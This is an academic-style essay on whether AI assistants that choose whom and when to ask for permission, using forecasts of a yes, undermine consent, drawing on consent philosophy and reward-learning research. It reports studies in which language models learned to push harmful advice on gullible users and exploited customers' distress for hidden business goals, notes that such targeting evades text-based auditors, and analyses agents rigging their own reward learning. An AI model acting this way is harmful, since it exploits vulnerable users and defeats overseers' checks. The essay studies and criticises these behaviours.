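If the bank ranks its customers by how likely they are to say yes, some at the top will have thought about investing and like the idea. Others may agree to most things. Suppose 200 of 10,000 customers are so trusting that they find it hard to say no, and 90% of them would agree, compared with 5% of the rest. If the bank asked everyone, it would get 670 yeses, 180 of them (27%) from the trusting group. If its forecaster could recognise only the trusting customers, the bank would ask those 200 and get 180 yeses and 20 refusals. The 90% acceptance rate would look excellent to the bank, but all the yeses would come from the trusting group.

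Two studies show that AI models can pick out such people, although in both the models also sent manipulative messages, which selective solicitation excludes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in training a small language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, the training made replies that had earned a thumbs-up more likely, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped improving. In one setting, users discussed problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging them to give in.

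Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody had told it to look for gullible people, but treating the two groups differently earned the highest ratings, and the users' descriptions contained enough clues to tell them apart. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the descriptions didn't say that those users were gullible. With 2% of users in the vulnerable group, the trained model also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, since such tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

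The users in this experiment were language models, and the researchers wrote the vulnerability into their descriptions, so it provides little evidence about how common such people are or how easily a system would spot them in real conversations. It does show that training on approval is enough to produce the targeting. This is relevant to selective solicitation because a yes to a permission request is also a form of approval.

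Much newer models will target vulnerable customers without any such training if a business gives them a goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 language models as customer assistants in 540 everyday scenarios, from travel to health, each with two options. They asked each model 20 times, with no goal, which option it would recommend, and kept only the scenarios in which it clearly preferred one. They then added an instruction to promote the other option, in a part of the prompt hidden from the customer. In one example, an airline customer said that money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund every time. With the goal, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

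To separate ordinary salesmanship from targeting, the researchers paired each message that disclosed a vulnerability with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then measured how often the reply used the customer's situation as a lever for the business's option. The targeting effect is:

(rise in such replies once the model has a goal, for vulnerable customers) − (the same rise for matched customers)

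Two language models labelled all 619,600 replies. On the replies where two human annotators agreed with each other, the models' joint labels matched theirs 96% of the time.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the business's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do so. The table shows the amount of targeting, in percentage points, under three versions of the instruction.

| Instruction to the model | Distress, open models | Lack of money, open models | Distress, closed models | Lack of money, closed models |
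|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the customer to choose this option | 6.7 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| The same, and hide the goal | 0.4 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 14.9 |
| The same as the first, with 100 points for success | 11.6 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 10.8 |

The third version is closest to selective solicitation because it also told the model to consider what the customer believes, wants and fears, and to write the reply most likely to succeed. This in effect asked the model to predict what would get a yes. Targeting increased in every column compared with the first version, though only slightly for closed models and lack of money. Since the instruction added both a score and a request to think about the customer, it's unclear from the study which of them mattered.

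The models didn't exploit every weakness. They took advantage of customers who lacked knowledge less than customers who had it, and having nobody to talk to made almost no difference. The models also differed from one another. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the business's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it fairly often, but was less likely to exploit a customer's lack of money than her comfortable finances. In one scenario it advised a customer short of money not to buy the seat selection it was told to sell. Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers can build safeguards into models.

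The scenarios were artificial, each conversation had a single reply, and the study measured what the assistants wrote, not what customers then did. For evidence of how people respond, Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on an older model had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

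A rule that allowed only truthful, unmanipulative requests would have stopped the behaviour in both studies. It would not have stopped the askers from first recognising, from a few cues, which customers were easier to persuade. An asker could use the same cues to send requests only to trusting customers, while giving all of them the same fair description of the plan.

Choosing whom to ask based on their vulnerability would be harder to catch than manipulation. Jiang and colleagues also trained software to find replies that exploit a customer's situation, and the best version was right 83% of the time when it could read both the customer's message and the reply. But it examines only the words of one conversation. If every customer the bank approaches gets the same polite question, the software has nothing to find, because vulnerability affected only whom the bank approached. An auditor would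 have to compare the customers the bank approached with those it passed over, and a bank has little reason to keep a record of the second group.

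## Whether each consent is impaired

An asker that chooses its moment, its words or the person it asks gets more yeses, but a defender of the practice can deny that this makes any single yes worse. The defence has four steps:

1. Only incompetence, ignorance, deception, coercion or manipulation impairs consent.
2. No request that a selective asker makes contains any of these.
3. How the asker selected a request is not part of the request.
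4. So each consent is unimpaired.

An everyday example supports this argument. An employee who wants a raise waits to ask until her boss has had a good week. If he agrees, her timing doesn't entitle him to take the raise back later. She didn't lie to him or threaten him, and he knew what he was agreeing to. If choosing a good time to ask impaired consent, people would rarely give unimpaired consent.

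The argument doesn't work as it stands, because its second step treats incompetence and ignorance as things a request can contain. They are conditions of the person who answers. A request to a drunk man can be polite and truthful, and his yes is still worth little. The step should say that the request contains no deception, coercion or manipulation, and that the holder was competent and informed when she answered.

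Once the defence includes that claim, it no longer covers every favourable moment. In the week of her father's funeral, Dana is less able than usual to weigh a plan, even if the assistant asks gently, so her yes is a poor basis for a standing permission over the couple's savings. That conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of manipulation.

A critic will find it harder to show that Dana's consent was impaired at the other two moments. On the quiet Sunday she read the plan twice with a clear head, and on the Wednesday she was neither tired nor especially attentive and happened to lean towards yes. If the assistant's conduct impairs these answers, then either it manipulated her despite being polite, or the first or third step is wrong.

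### Whether waiting can be manipulation

Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Newer accounts focus on the hidden exploitation of weaknesses or on the manipulator's indifference to reasons. The table shows whether, according to each account, the assistant manipulated Dana by waiting for one of the one-in-ten moments when Dana would agree.

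| What makes an influence manipulative | Week of the funeral | Clear Sunday | Undecided Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses reason | Only on a loose reading | No | Only on a loose reading |
| It tricks someone into a faulty state of mind | Only if using a state she is already in counts | Only if silence about the timing misleads her | Only if silence about the timing misleads her |
| It applies pressure | No | No | No |
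| It secretly exploits a weakness | Yes | No | Only if indecision is a weakness |
| It is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons | Yes, if choosing a moment counts as a means | The same | The same |

According to Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the most popular view is that manipulation bypasses or subverts rational decision-making. Taken literally, bypassing means producing behaviour without any input from deliberation, as people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising does. Dana deliberates on all three occasions, though badly in the week of the funeral, so on this reading nobody has manipulated her. But the literal reading is too narrow, because it also implies that guilt trips aren't manipulative.

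A looser reading counts any non-rational influence, including Dana's mood on the Wednesday. But Cohen objects that we don't normally think people are manipulating anyone when they smile at a clerk or dress up for a job interview, though they too rely on non-rational influence. Yet his own list of manipulations in an ordinary morning includes the precise timing of a political leader's televised address. Timing can evidently be either good manners or manipulation, and asking whether it bypasses reason doesn't distinguish the two.

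Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception from beliefs to other states of mind. In Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. On the Wednesday, cheerful headlines may have drawn Dana's attention away from the risk, but the assistant only made use of that distraction. If the wrong lies in putting someone into a faulty state, there is little to object to when an asker finds her already in one, even in the week of the funeral. This looks like a gap in the account, since taking advantage of a person's confusion can be as bad as causing it. The only false belief the assistant might itself be responsible for is Dana's belief about why it asked when it did.

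On pressure accounts of manipulation, the assistant never manipulates, because it attaches no cost to refusing. The standard case is a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient turns down a drug. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the earliest philosophical papers on manipulation, gave a broader account, on which people manipulate by deceiving someone or by playing on a supposed weakness. This account covers the case of Dana, who is grieving and whose tiredness is why the assistant expects a yes.

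Weakness is also central to the best-known account of manipulation online. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how she makes them. An influence is covert if its target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. The assistant's timing is covert, since Dana could examine her reasons all evening without discovering the forecast. By this definition, the assistant manipulates her in the week of the funeral, when it also exploits a vulnerability, but not on the Sunday, when she has none to exploit.

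Whether the Wednesday request is manipulative depends on whether being undecided is a vulnerability. Indecision makes Dana easier to win over, and an asker can use it just as it can use fatigue. But fatigue makes her worse at judging the plan, whereas indecision may be the right response to a plan with real attractions and risks. If being undecided were always a vulnerability, anyone who made a well-timed case to an undecided voter would be exploiting it. So on this account the Wednesday request is probably not manipulative. The verdict would change if Dana's leaning varied between evenings for a worse reason, for example if she leaned towards yes only after reading market news that she regularly misunderstood.

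The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows the case of a father who repeatedly tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. The father's tactics are manipulative even though they are obvious. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. In Noggle's summary, the manipulator uses a method without regard for whether it reveals reasons for the target to do what he wants. Because "careless" suggested laziness, Klenk renamed the fault indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* and asked what explains the manipulator's choice of means. For example, someone who shares fake news to show which group he belongs to didn't choose it to reveal reasons.

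On this account, the assistant seems to be at fault every time. It chose Wednesday because Dana would agree, and it would have chosen a moment of panic for the same reason. Dana could see the reasons best on the Sunday, but that was a lucky by-product of the forecast. However, the employee who waits for her boss's good week also chooses the day to get a yes, so she seems to be at fault too. A defender could answer that "means" refers to what the asker says, and that the assistant's description of the plan does reveal the reasons. On that reading, neither the assistant nor the employee is at fault as long as they describe their proposals fairly.

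Even if the choice of moment counts as a means, it doesn't follow that Dana's yes on Sunday is defective. She attended to the plan, understood it and agreed for reasons she would stand by. The assistant's indifference is a fault in the assistant, and it didn't affect how well she thought. A defender of the first step assumes that manipulation always impairs consent, but on Klenk's account it need not.

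An older example supports the opposite view. The philosopher Moti Gorin imagines that James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies, and knows that Jacques would see no point in living if there were no God. James gives him good arguments against God's existence, and Jacques kills himself, as James hoped. Jacques reasoned well throughout, yet Gorin thinks James manipulated him. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, raises a similar worry that people can reason well under a nudge while its designers use that reasoning for their own ends. This gives Dana a complaint on the Sunday if the bank is using her good sense to sell her something that suits the bank better than it suits her. But a shopkeeper who stocks good bread and counts on sensible customers also uses their judgement to make money. James's case troubles us because he intends harm, and a fair investment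 plan involves nothing comparable.

### Who is doing the influencing

A defender can object that waiting doesn't influence anyone. Cohen describes manipulations as aiming to influence people's beliefs, preferences, choices, emotions or moods. Dana's beliefs and moods on the Wednesday were what they would have been without the assistant, and the question it finally asked was honest.

The distinction in Noggle's entry between manipulating a person and manipulating her situation offers a reply. In an example of Rudinow's, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. He deceived the officer, but he used the rules to get past the psychiatrist. The assistant treats Dana somewhat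 as he treated the psychiatrist, by taking advantage of the rule that a yes binds whenever she gives it. If that is manipulation, it manipulates the arrangement for getting permission without affecting how well she thinks on the Wednesday.

A further doubt is whether the assistant, as software, can manipulate anyone. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) report in *Online manipulation* that most theorists think manipulators must act intentionally. The philosopher Marcia Baron, who agrees, notes that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone unintentionally. If software can't have intentions, the assistant is only a tool, and the manipulator, if there is one, is the bank that set it to collect yeses. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University), which considers recommender systems and generative AI, focuses instead on whether an influence is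 non-accidental. The assistant's timing is not accidental on either view, so the bank can't excuse it by saying that no employee chose to ask Dana that evening.

### When the asker's conduct affects the yes

The third step separates the request from its selection, but the conclusion depends on the stronger claim that nothing outside the request and the holder's own condition can impair her consent. The earlier comparison with an assistant that asks on a fixed date also depends on this claim, because it treats the two Wednesday yeses as equal.

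Work on coercion casts doubt on that assumption. In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) compares two threats to the owner of a struggling nightclub. In one, a customer threatens to stop coming unless he is let into the VIP area. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000 in profit, which it can't afford to lose, so the owner gives in both times. Dougherty argues that the owner acts equally voluntarily in each case, but that his consent is valid only in the first, because customers are entitled to take their business elsewhere but not to spread lies. So of two equally voluntary yeses, one can be valid and the other invalid because of how the other party got them.

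According to his explanation, the Complaint Principle, someone's consent is invalid if she gives it only because another person has imposed a penalty on refusing, she has a legitimate complaint against that penalty, and the complaint concerns the way it changes her incentives. The exception is when she is sincerely authorising someone to act for her in circumstances that the person she authorises can't control. The third condition excludes irrelevant complaints. If the customer had promised never to make even a lawful threat, and then threatened to stay away, the owner could complain about the broken promise, but his consent would still be valid.

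Dougherty limits the principle to penalties, and the assistant imposes none. He does suggest that it could be extended to offers by first asking whether the person has a complaint against receiving the offer. If the principle were extended further, to timing, Dana's yes would be invalid if she agreed only because the assistant chose that moment to ask, and if she has a legitimate complaint against that choice that concerns its effect on her decision.

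If she is asked in the week of the funeral, she has a complaint, because it is wrong for anyone to use her grief to get at her savings. If she is asked on the Sunday, she has no such complaint, because the choice of moment helped her to decide well. If she is asked on the Wednesday, the extended principle doesn't settle whether she has a complaint. Dougherty acknowledges that his explanation relies on a separate account of which threats are wrong, and a critic here would need a separate account of why it is wrong to choose an evening because she is expected to say yes then.

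Dougherty's later paper, *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (2020), is more favourable to the defence. He argues that consent is invalid if the giver agrees because she thinks she would or might suffer an illegitimate penalty for refusing, even if the other party didn't cause this fear and doesn't know about it. He sets aside cases in which someone wears a person down or overwhelms her with emotion without changing her options, but adds that, if his principle is right, a broader account should also look at the giver's beliefs. On the Wednesday, Dana's beliefs about the plan are the same whether the assistant used a forecast or a calendar, so this approach gives the two yeses the same force, unless her beliefs about why it asked differ.

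In *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, Kiener (2021) looks at the person who receives the consent. He starts from a case by Joseph Millum in which a thug threatens to beat up a woman unless she gets a tattoo, and she asks a tattooist, who can't stop the thug, to go ahead. Kiener thinks her consent is valid because the threat merely motivated it. It would be invalid if the tattooist had obtained it through coercion, which he could do by joining in the threat, exploiting it, or refusing her an easy way out. Charging five times his usual price would exploit the threat, and would invalidate her consent to the price but not to the tattoo. He would refuse her an easy way out if the thug were a fan of his work who would have backed down after a phone call, and he didn't make one.

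If we extend the view beyond coercion, Dana's grief can take the place of the thug. The assistant didn't cause her exhaustion, but it could easily have spared her from deciding in that state by waiting until she had slept. In another of Kiener's cases, a surgeon fails to notice that an uncle is forcing his niece to donate a kidney. The surgeon should have noticed and could have given her a confidential way out, and Kiener holds that her consent is invalid. The fixed-date assistant is in a similar position if it has read Dana's messages about the funeral and asks on schedule anyway. The timing isn't just bad luck, because the assistant had reason to know about her state and could have moved the date.

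Neither extension covers the Wednesday, when Dana is not in a bad situation that someone could exploit or release her from. Kiener's broader position might cover it. Kiener (2023) holds that consent is voluntary if and only if the process of obtaining it fits certain principles of interpersonal justification. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (2021) applies the same idea to nudges, holding that they undermine consent if and only if nobody could justify them to the patient in this way. On this view, the process of obtaining consent helps determine its force, so the asker could no longer rely on the third step.

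Suppose Dana asks why the assistant put the question to her on Wednesday. The actual reason is that she would have said no on Tuesday or Thursday, which she could hardly accept as a justification. "You had time to read it" would justify the timing, but it isn't why the assistant chose Wednesday. The assistant could add that it thinks the plan is good for her and wanted to give it a fair chance. That is a better answer, but it would be equally true of a plan the assistant had asked about on Tuesday. How strict the test is depends on its principles. If they allow each side in a bargain to pursue its own interests, a salesman may choose his moment, and Dana can complain only if she had reason to think the assistant wasn't acting as a salesman.

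### The conditions of the choice

The first step lists the ways in which consent can fail, and the list may be too short. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses people whose preferences are their own but arose from injustice. One person gives away an ornament because a bullying family trained her never to want anything for herself. Nobody deceives or coerces her when she offers it, and she endorses her own generosity, but Pettigrew thinks taking it would still be somewhat wrong. He contrasts her with someone who has a child under social pressure and comes to value parenthood by paying close attention to raising the child. If that person agrees to a second child, the consent is fully effective, because paying attention allowed them to make up their own mind.

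So consent can fall short in ways that aren't on the list. This doesn't help Dana directly, because neither the assistant nor any injustice shaped her preferences. But Pettigrew's emphasis on attention fits the differences between Dana's three moments. She attended closely to the plan on the Sunday, hardly at all in the week of the funeral, and to an ordinary degree on the Wednesday.

T. M. Scanlon's account of the value of choice starts from why people want a say in what happens to them. Their choices tend to lead to results they will be happy with, choosing expresses who they are, and taking a decision away from someone can imply that she isn't competent to make it. Scanlon argues that a person's choice helps to justify an outcome to her only if she had the opportunity to choose under good enough conditions, so her saying yes is not enough by itself.

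Dana's Wednesday yes keeps much of this value if it covers a single €200 investment made that night. It reflects what she wants at the time, and nobody has treated her as incompetent. It keeps much less if it is a standing permission. Suppose the assistant invests once a week for a year. If it asked her each time at an ordinary moment, she would approve about five of the 52 investments, so her yes is a bad guide to what she will be happy with. The bank could easily provide better conditions by asking about smaller commitments or fixing the date beforehand. On Scanlon's account, the ease of providing a remedy counts against someone who didn't provide it.

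Onora O'Neill, whose view of informed consent Cohen relied on to defend nudges, gives a more demanding test than the absence of threats. On her Kantian view, someone's agreement matters only if they had a real possibility of refusing, so that they could have stopped the proposal or changed its terms. Dana seems to have had this, since she could have stopped the investment by pressing the "no" button on the screen. She was still able to press it even though a forecaster knew she wouldn't, just as I can order liver even if a friend is certain I won't eat it.

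O'Neill's reason for condemning deception is more troublesome for the assistant. She argues that deceived people can't agree to or refuse what is hidden from them. Dana could refuse the plan, but she couldn't refuse the policy of asking her only on evenings when she was likely to say yes, because she didn't know about it. Whether this affects her consent to the plan depends on whether she needed to know about the policy.

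### What Dana did not know

Under Director's test, information matters to consent if it could change someone's decision. Learning that the assistant waited for a favourable evening could probably change Dana's. Whether it should change her decision is a better question, since people can also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the plan, such as annoyance at being studied.

There is a good reason why it should. On the Wednesday, Dana may well mistake a passing mood for a settled view, while the forecast is that she will oppose the plan on most other days. If she gives a standing permission, it will therefore authorise dozens of investments that she wouldn't want at the time. A reasonable person would find this relevant, and so would Dana. The forecast matters much less if she is agreeing only to a single investment that night.

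Dana's consent to the single investment probably isn't impaired, but her standing permission on the Wednesday is, because she lacked an important fact that the assistant had. A defender could say that this is a fact about Dana, and that nobody owes people information about themselves. A neighbour who borrows her car needn't add that she is usually less generous. But the neighbour has only a vague impression of her habits, which she knows better than he does, whereas the assistant has a record of her answers and a specific estimate that she couldn't easily make for herself. Chwang's reasons for requiring more of doctors than of bicycle sellers apply here too.

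This also settles most of what the trickery account left open. Klenk argues that hiding one's aims or means is deception in a broad sense, even if the victim forms no belief about them. He cites Gorin's norm against hiding intentions that are relevant to the other person's interests. The assistant's reason for asking on Wednesday is relevant to Dana's interests if she is about to sign away a year of decisions. The assistant told her nothing false, but it withheld information that would have corrected a natural mistake.

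Specific disclosure would therefore cure part of the defect. She would need a message such as "I waited eleven days to ask you this, because I expected you to refuse on the others", rather than a line in the terms saying that the bank "may contact you at convenient times". If she still agrees, she does so knowing that her mood is unusual, and the complaint about ignorance no longer applies.

Disclosure would help much less in the week of the funeral. Dana might hear that the assistant was asking because she was exhausted and agree anyway to get rid of the question. In another of Gorin's cases, which Klenk uses, an employee openly tries to beat a recovering alcoholic to a promotion by offering her drinks. She gives in after a stressful event, her work suffers, and she loses the promotion. The employee's openness does not repair the choice she made in a weak moment.

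Even in the Wednesday case, disclosure is a limited remedy, because the asker can also forecast its effect on the answer. Suppose Dana would agree at one moment in ten without the disclosure and at one in fifty with it. If each day counts as one moment, an assistant with a perfect forecast would wait 50 days on average instead of ten, then disclose fully and get a yes. Her consent would then be informed, and nothing in the first step's list would count against it. But the assistant would still have chosen the evening because it predicted a yes, so any remaining objection has to be about that choice of timing.

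### Asking for a raise

The employee who waits for a good week has to be reconsidered, because she also kept quiet about her timing. If Dana's standing permission is impaired and the boss's agreement isn't, some difference between the cases must explain why. They differ in how many people the asker can target, how accurately the asker can predict a yes, the stakes, mutual knowledge, and who benefits.

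Scale can't explain why a single yes would be impaired. The boss's agreement would be no worse if ten thousand other employees had also waited for a good week to ask, and Dana's would be no better if she were the bank's only customer.

Accuracy matters more, though only indirectly. Suppose a boss would agree on one day in ten, and his employee recognizes 60% of those days but also mistakes 40% of the other days for them. When she asks, she has only about a 14% chance of success, compared with 67% for the assistant in the earlier example. Her timing is therefore weak evidence about whether his yes is unusual for him, and she has little to disclose. Couples married for thirty years may predict each other far better, and we don't doubt their agreements, but both partners usually know how well they can predict each other.

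Higher stakes only worsen an existing defect in consent. If Dana knew everything about the timing, her yes wouldn't be suspect just because the sum was large. The boss would have more reason to mind what the employee had kept from him if he were giving away his own savings, but he is spending the firm's money on one salary, which he can review next year.

Mutual knowledge seems to matter most. The boss knows that employees choose when to ask for a raise, and he probably did the same when he was an employee. He can discount their timing, or say that he never discusses pay on a Friday. We can test this by changing only what each side knows. If the employee had secretly read the boss's sleep tracker for months to find the right morning, he would have a grievance, even though she asked just as politely. And if Dana had told the assistant, "I always say no when I'm busy, so catch me in a good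 mood," the assistant would be helping her by waiting.

Who benefits matters mostly because it affects what the holder can assume. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of the relationship between the two people, and those terms vary from one relationship to another. An employee who asks for a raise is openly asking for herself. Suppose the boss's secretary, who keeps his diary and screens his calls, uses what she learns to time her own request. She might use the same words as any other employee, but he gave her that access for his purposes, so he would be entitled to reconsider his answer when he found out.

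Dana's assistant is closer to the secretary. It learned her moods by helping her, and she may reasonably assume that it raises things when it is useful for her to consider them. Its silence about the timing is therefore more misleading than the employee's, because Dana may take its asking on Wednesday as advice that Wednesday was a sensible day to decide, while a boss would not take a request for a raise as advice about when to decide.

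## When the asker's choices settle the answer

Suppose every yes the assistant collects is valid. Dana was rested on the Wednesday, knew why the assistant asked her then, and agreed to a single €200 investment. The pattern of asking could still be wrong if the assistant's choices did more than hers to decide whether the money moved. Computer scientists have analysed a similar problem in agents that learn their goals by asking people.

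### Choosing a career by choosing a parent

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function (the rule that scores its results) while already trying to score well. In their running example, a child undecided between banking and medicine asks one parent, whose answer settles the question. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child scores 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". A child that wants a high score therefore has a reason to prefer the answer "banker".

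If the parents always agree, the child can ask either of them and discover what both think. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. The right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's actions affect only how much it learns about that function.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child can't favour banking, since it has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. But if the mother would have said "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career still depends on whom it asks. This process is unriggable because the agent can't shift the expected result, but the agent's choices still influence the actual result.

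If a child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, so asking is a riggable process.

To state the condition exactly, write *h* for a complete history of what the agent does and observes, *R* for a reward function, and *π* for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The average reward function after a history is:

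*e*(*h*) = sum over all *R* of P(*R* given *h*) × *R*

The process is unriggable if, from every point the agent might reach, the following sum is the same for every policy *π*:

sum over all *h* of P(*h* given *π*) × *e*(*h*)

In the toss-up, asking either parent gives an even mixture of the two reward functions. When the child knows that its parents disagree, asking the mother gives the banker's function and asking the father gives the doctor's, so the sum depends on the policy.

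Unriggability doesn't rule out all manipulation. In another example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides which colour it will play and want to win. Before the toss, it can swap which colour it will want to win, without changing which side it plays. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because it then has to lose the game to get what it wants, which is much easier than winning.

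### What the agents did

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on the career problem in a grid of 12 squares. From the starting square, money is one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor's. An agent that asks neither parent gives each function half weight.

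A standard agent adopts the first answer it hears. The researchers compared it with an agent that always treats what the mother would say as correct, and they scored both against the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
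| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer a toss-up | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career with equal chance | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother will say "banker", the standard agent already knows this, but it still walks to her and back because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids them, because it can keep counting the money at half value if it asks nobody, even though the money is worth nothing by the mother's answer. In the toss-up, the agent asks the father, because his answer looks as good to it as the mother's and he is closer. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then gets −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45.

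The trip to the mother is an example of what Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty, because going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions. In a starker version without the grid, the child loses an extra point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child asks her anyway, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father.

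They prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if one can relabel its reward functions so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each function with another, and each mixture of functions with the same mixture of their replacements, without changing how the agent learns.

The proof constructs such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, A and B, lead to different expected reward functions. Under the new labels, every reward function gives one point more after B than after A. The function that A leads to gives 1 after A, and the function that B leads to gives 0 after B. The agent compares 1 with 0 and chooses A, although B scores higher under every function it might end up with. This can't happen in an unriggable process, where the expected reward function is the same after either action, so an action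 that is better under every function is also better on average.

### Acting on the answer the agent would have got

To remove the incentive, Armstrong and colleagues make the reward function depend on what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some default way. They illustrate this with a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise the function that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that function. If it is told to maximise whatever function will be there in an hour, it can write its own. But if it is told to maximise the function that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. The comparison agent in the grid follows the same principle. Its default is to walk east to the mother, so the correct answer is whatever she would have said if it had done so, even if it never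 goes near her.

The construction has several limits. Someone has to choose the default, which made the mother the authority in the grid but would have made the father the authority if it had been westward. Someone also has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, a problem the paper leaves open. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a lot in advance. They also describe an algebraic way to make any process unriggable, but it can give the agent reward functions outside the range of the originals. In one case the new function is one and a half times one original minus half of the other, which gives the agent a reason to do badly on a goal that somebody might want.

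### From careers to permissions

The paper is about what an agent should aim at rather than what it may do, but its definitions carry over if Dana's answers on different evenings replace the parents' answers. Suppose the assistant must ask her exactly once. If her answer never changed, the date wouldn't matter and the process would be uninfluenceable. If her answer varies and the assistant can't predict it, the chance of a yes is 10% on any date, so the process is unriggable. With a forecast, the assistant can raise that chance to 67% by choosing when to ask, given the error rates assumed earlier, so the process is riggable.

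The incentive to accept a loss to get the preferred answer carries over too. Suppose a bank gives Dana a €40 bonus if she decides by Friday where to keep her savings, even if she decides to leave them where they are. Her assistant needs her permission to move them, and it expects her to say no if asked this week and yes if asked on Monday. An assistant that gets credit only for yeses will wait until Monday, even though Dana then loses the €40 whatever she answers.

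The chess example shows why a normal acceptance rate doesn't rule out selective asking. Suppose the assistant has 20 proposals, ten that earn the bank money and ten that cost it money, and Dana would agree to each at half of the times she might be asked. If asked at random times, she would approve about five of each kind. An assistant that could predict her answers well could ask about the profitable proposals when she would agree and the others when she would refuse. She would still approve ten of the 20, but all ten would be proposals that earn the bank money.

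The analogy fails for the agent that avoids its parents, because that agent takes the money without asking. When Dana's assistant doesn't ask, her savings stay where they are. The agent is closer to someone who presumes consent, since it acts on a half-weighted guess instead of an answer. The analogy holds again once Dana has given standing permission. The assistant can then invest without asking, and if it predicts that asking again would lead her to withdraw that permission, it does better by its own measure if it doesn't ask.

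The trip to the mother is a waste if the agent's task is to find out which reward function is right, since it already knows, but the trip may not be a waste if the agent needs permission. Dana's assistant may be almost certain that she will say yes to the investment, but it has no permission until she does, even if it learns nothing new by asking.

Armstrong and colleagues would like an agent's learning to depend on facts that its actions can't alter, but before Dana answers, there is no fact about whether she has given permission. *Permissive consent*, a philosophical paper on what kind of act consent is, argues that a person consents by acting in a way that is meant to change what others have reason to do, not by consenting in their mind and then reporting it. If so, a method of getting permission can be uninfluenceable only in the trivial case of someone whose answer would never vary.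 Dana's willingness on an average day is a fact that an asker could try to discover, but discovering it wouldn't give the asker permission.

For the same reason, the counterfactual construction can't replace the question. Even if the assistant correctly worked out that Dana would have said yes on a date fixed in advance, acting on that would presume her consent. The construction could serve only as a rule for deciding whether to ask.

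### The control argument

Riggability describes the asker's power over the result. Turning this into a complaint on the holder's behalf takes an account of what permission is for. *Permissive consent* suggests, following Scanlon among others, that people can permit things because they have a basic interest in deciding whether, when and for whom to make exceptions to their rights. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, calls a view of this kind the Gate Opener Model. On this model, the main function of consent is to give its holder control over whether other people can act in certain ways. An argument against selective solicitation can start from there:

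1. The power to give permission is valuable because it gives its holder control over what others may do.
2. If an asker uses a forecast to choose the moment, the person or the wording, its choices largely determine whether it gets a yes.
3. To that extent, the holder has less control.
4. So selective solicitation deprives the holder of some of what the power is for, even if each yes is valid.

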